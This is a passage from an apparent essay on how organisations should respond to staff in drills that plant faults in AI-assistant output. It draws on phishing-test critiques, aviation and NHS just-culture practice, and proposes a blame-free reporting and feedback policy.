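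The claim that threats don't work is probably too strong, since repeat mistakes halved among warned employees in the Swiss trial. The claim that fear of punishment stops people from reporting fits what hospital staff and office workers say about blame, but nobody appears to have tested it in a randomised trial of sanctions. An organisation that needs reports more than it needs fewer clicks still has good reason to follow the NCSC's advice.

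Google's security team objects to surprise phishing tests. Its *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024) compares them to early fire drills, which were also unannounced and were more likely to injure people than to improve their chances of survival. Better doors, exits and sprinklers saved lives, and drills became practice sessions announced in advance. US government rules require Google to run phishing tests, but the team says they annoy staff and generate thousands of needless reports for its responders. It would rather send an email that begins "Hello! I am a Phishing Email" and asks people to report it. The organisers could then measure how quickly the first report arrives and reaches the security team.

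An AI assistant's summary could carry a similar label. This would test the reporting channel without deceiving anyone, but it wouldn't show whether staff notice an unlabelled fault. Google can more easily do without that information because it uses login methods that phishing can't defeat. Some AI systems can have comparable protection, such as a rule that two people must approve any change to a bank account. The case for an unannounced drill is stronger where an organisation has no such safeguard and relies on one employee to notice the change, but this doesn't strengthen the case for punishing an employee who misses it.

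### Just culture

Aviation and medicine have long faced the same dilemma. If managers punish every error, people hide errors, but if they never punish anyone, reckless people carry on. The usual compromise is called a just culture. A common version, associated with the engineer and lawyer David Marx, separates three kinds of conduct, illustrated here with the accounts clerk who approves an AI agent's weekly payments.

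| Conduct | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The clerk checks the file but overlooks three blank order numbers | Support the clerk and make the blanks easier to see |
| Risky habit | The clerk approves the file unopened, as everyone does when payments are late | Coach the clerk and allow time for checking |
| Reckless conduct | The clerk sees that a payment is going to the wrong account and approves it anyway | Discipline |

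A drill's results would list all three clerks as people who did not report. Activity logs may show who opened the file, but a manager usually has to ask why someone approved it.

In US aviation, people who report their own mistakes also get formal protection. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details and returns a dated slip as proof of the report. The FAA can still record a violation it learns of in some other way, but it normally imposes no fine or licence suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the person reported it within ten days, and the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the past five years. This gives people a reason to report their mistakes promptly, though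 the protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

NHS England's *A just culture guide for information governance and cyber security* applies similar ideas to data incidents. Staff who freely admit an inadvertent error should not normally face sanctions, but gross negligence and deliberate acts remain punishable. In its case study, a doctor who had started work without time for induction entered her password on a phishing site. She later saw a warning about the email, but said nothing because the systems still worked. Her employer, a healthcare trust, was also reluctant to report the incident, because it was the fourth of its kind that year and the trust feared regulatory action. The trust concluded that she should have reported the mistake but that it shared the responsibility, and it changed its policy to give new staff time for security training.

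### A feedback policy for AI drills

The policy below combines these findings. Its application to AI systems is a proposal, and the last column separates the evidence from judgment.

| Rule | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Thank everyone who reports in good faith, including those who are wrong | Some evidence that thanks for correct reports help. Extending them to false reports is a judgment, and Jensen and colleagues' results point the other way |
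| Reply quickly and say what will happen next | NCSC advice and complaints from staff who got no answer. Nobody has tested a particular deadline |
| Give credit for late reports by people who first acted on the output | Judgment, with precedents in aviation and the Florida contest |
| Publish results for teams, never for individuals | Survey evidence that public shaming hurts people, and the unreliability of individual scores |
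| Repair the tool and the reporting channel before blaming users | Mostly judgment. Better displays reduced unsafe approvals in some experiments |

The same first reply can go to everyone, whether the anomaly is real, planted or imaginary.

> Thank you for reporting this. Someone is looking into it, and you don't need to do anything else. We will tell you what we found by the end of tomorrow.

If the output was normal, the second reply should explain why and invite the person to report again. When false alarms become a burden, the organisation can add triage staff or better filters, or show people examples of normal output. If someone floods the channel in bad faith, their manager can deal with it privately.

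Late reports deserve more than a quarter of a point. Suppose an insurance employee copies the false line about the bank account into a customer's file at 10:00, then realises the mistake and reports it at 14:00. That report is especially valuable because it shows where the false information has gone. The control team should thank the employee as warmly as other reporters and count the report separately, so that the credit doesn't distort the noticing rate.

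Organisations should not rank teams by their results, because managers may then coach staff for drills or discourage them from admitting mistakes. Publishing what the organisation changed is more useful. For example, the insurer might announce that 18 people reported the false line, that their reports took more than two hours to get from the service desk to the duty manager, and that the desk now has the manager's direct number.

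Extra training should be open to everyone and take place during working hours. Making it compulsory after several misses, as the reliance-drill proposal suggests, would force many ordinary employees to attend. If everyone has a 72 percent chance of missing each anomaly, as in the first round of the coding study, 37 percent will miss three in a row by chance (0.72³). A private conversation about workload, the display and how the person checks output is a better response to repeated misses. If someone still can't check a high-risk task reliably, the manager can add a second reviewer or reassign that task without treating the change as a punishment.

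Organizations should never discipline someone for a drill result alone. Discipline is appropriate when separate evidence shows that someone knowingly approved harmful output, deliberately concealed a fault or retaliated against a colleague who reported one. Staff should know these exceptions before the first drill, so they don't have to guess whether admitting an honest mistake is safe.
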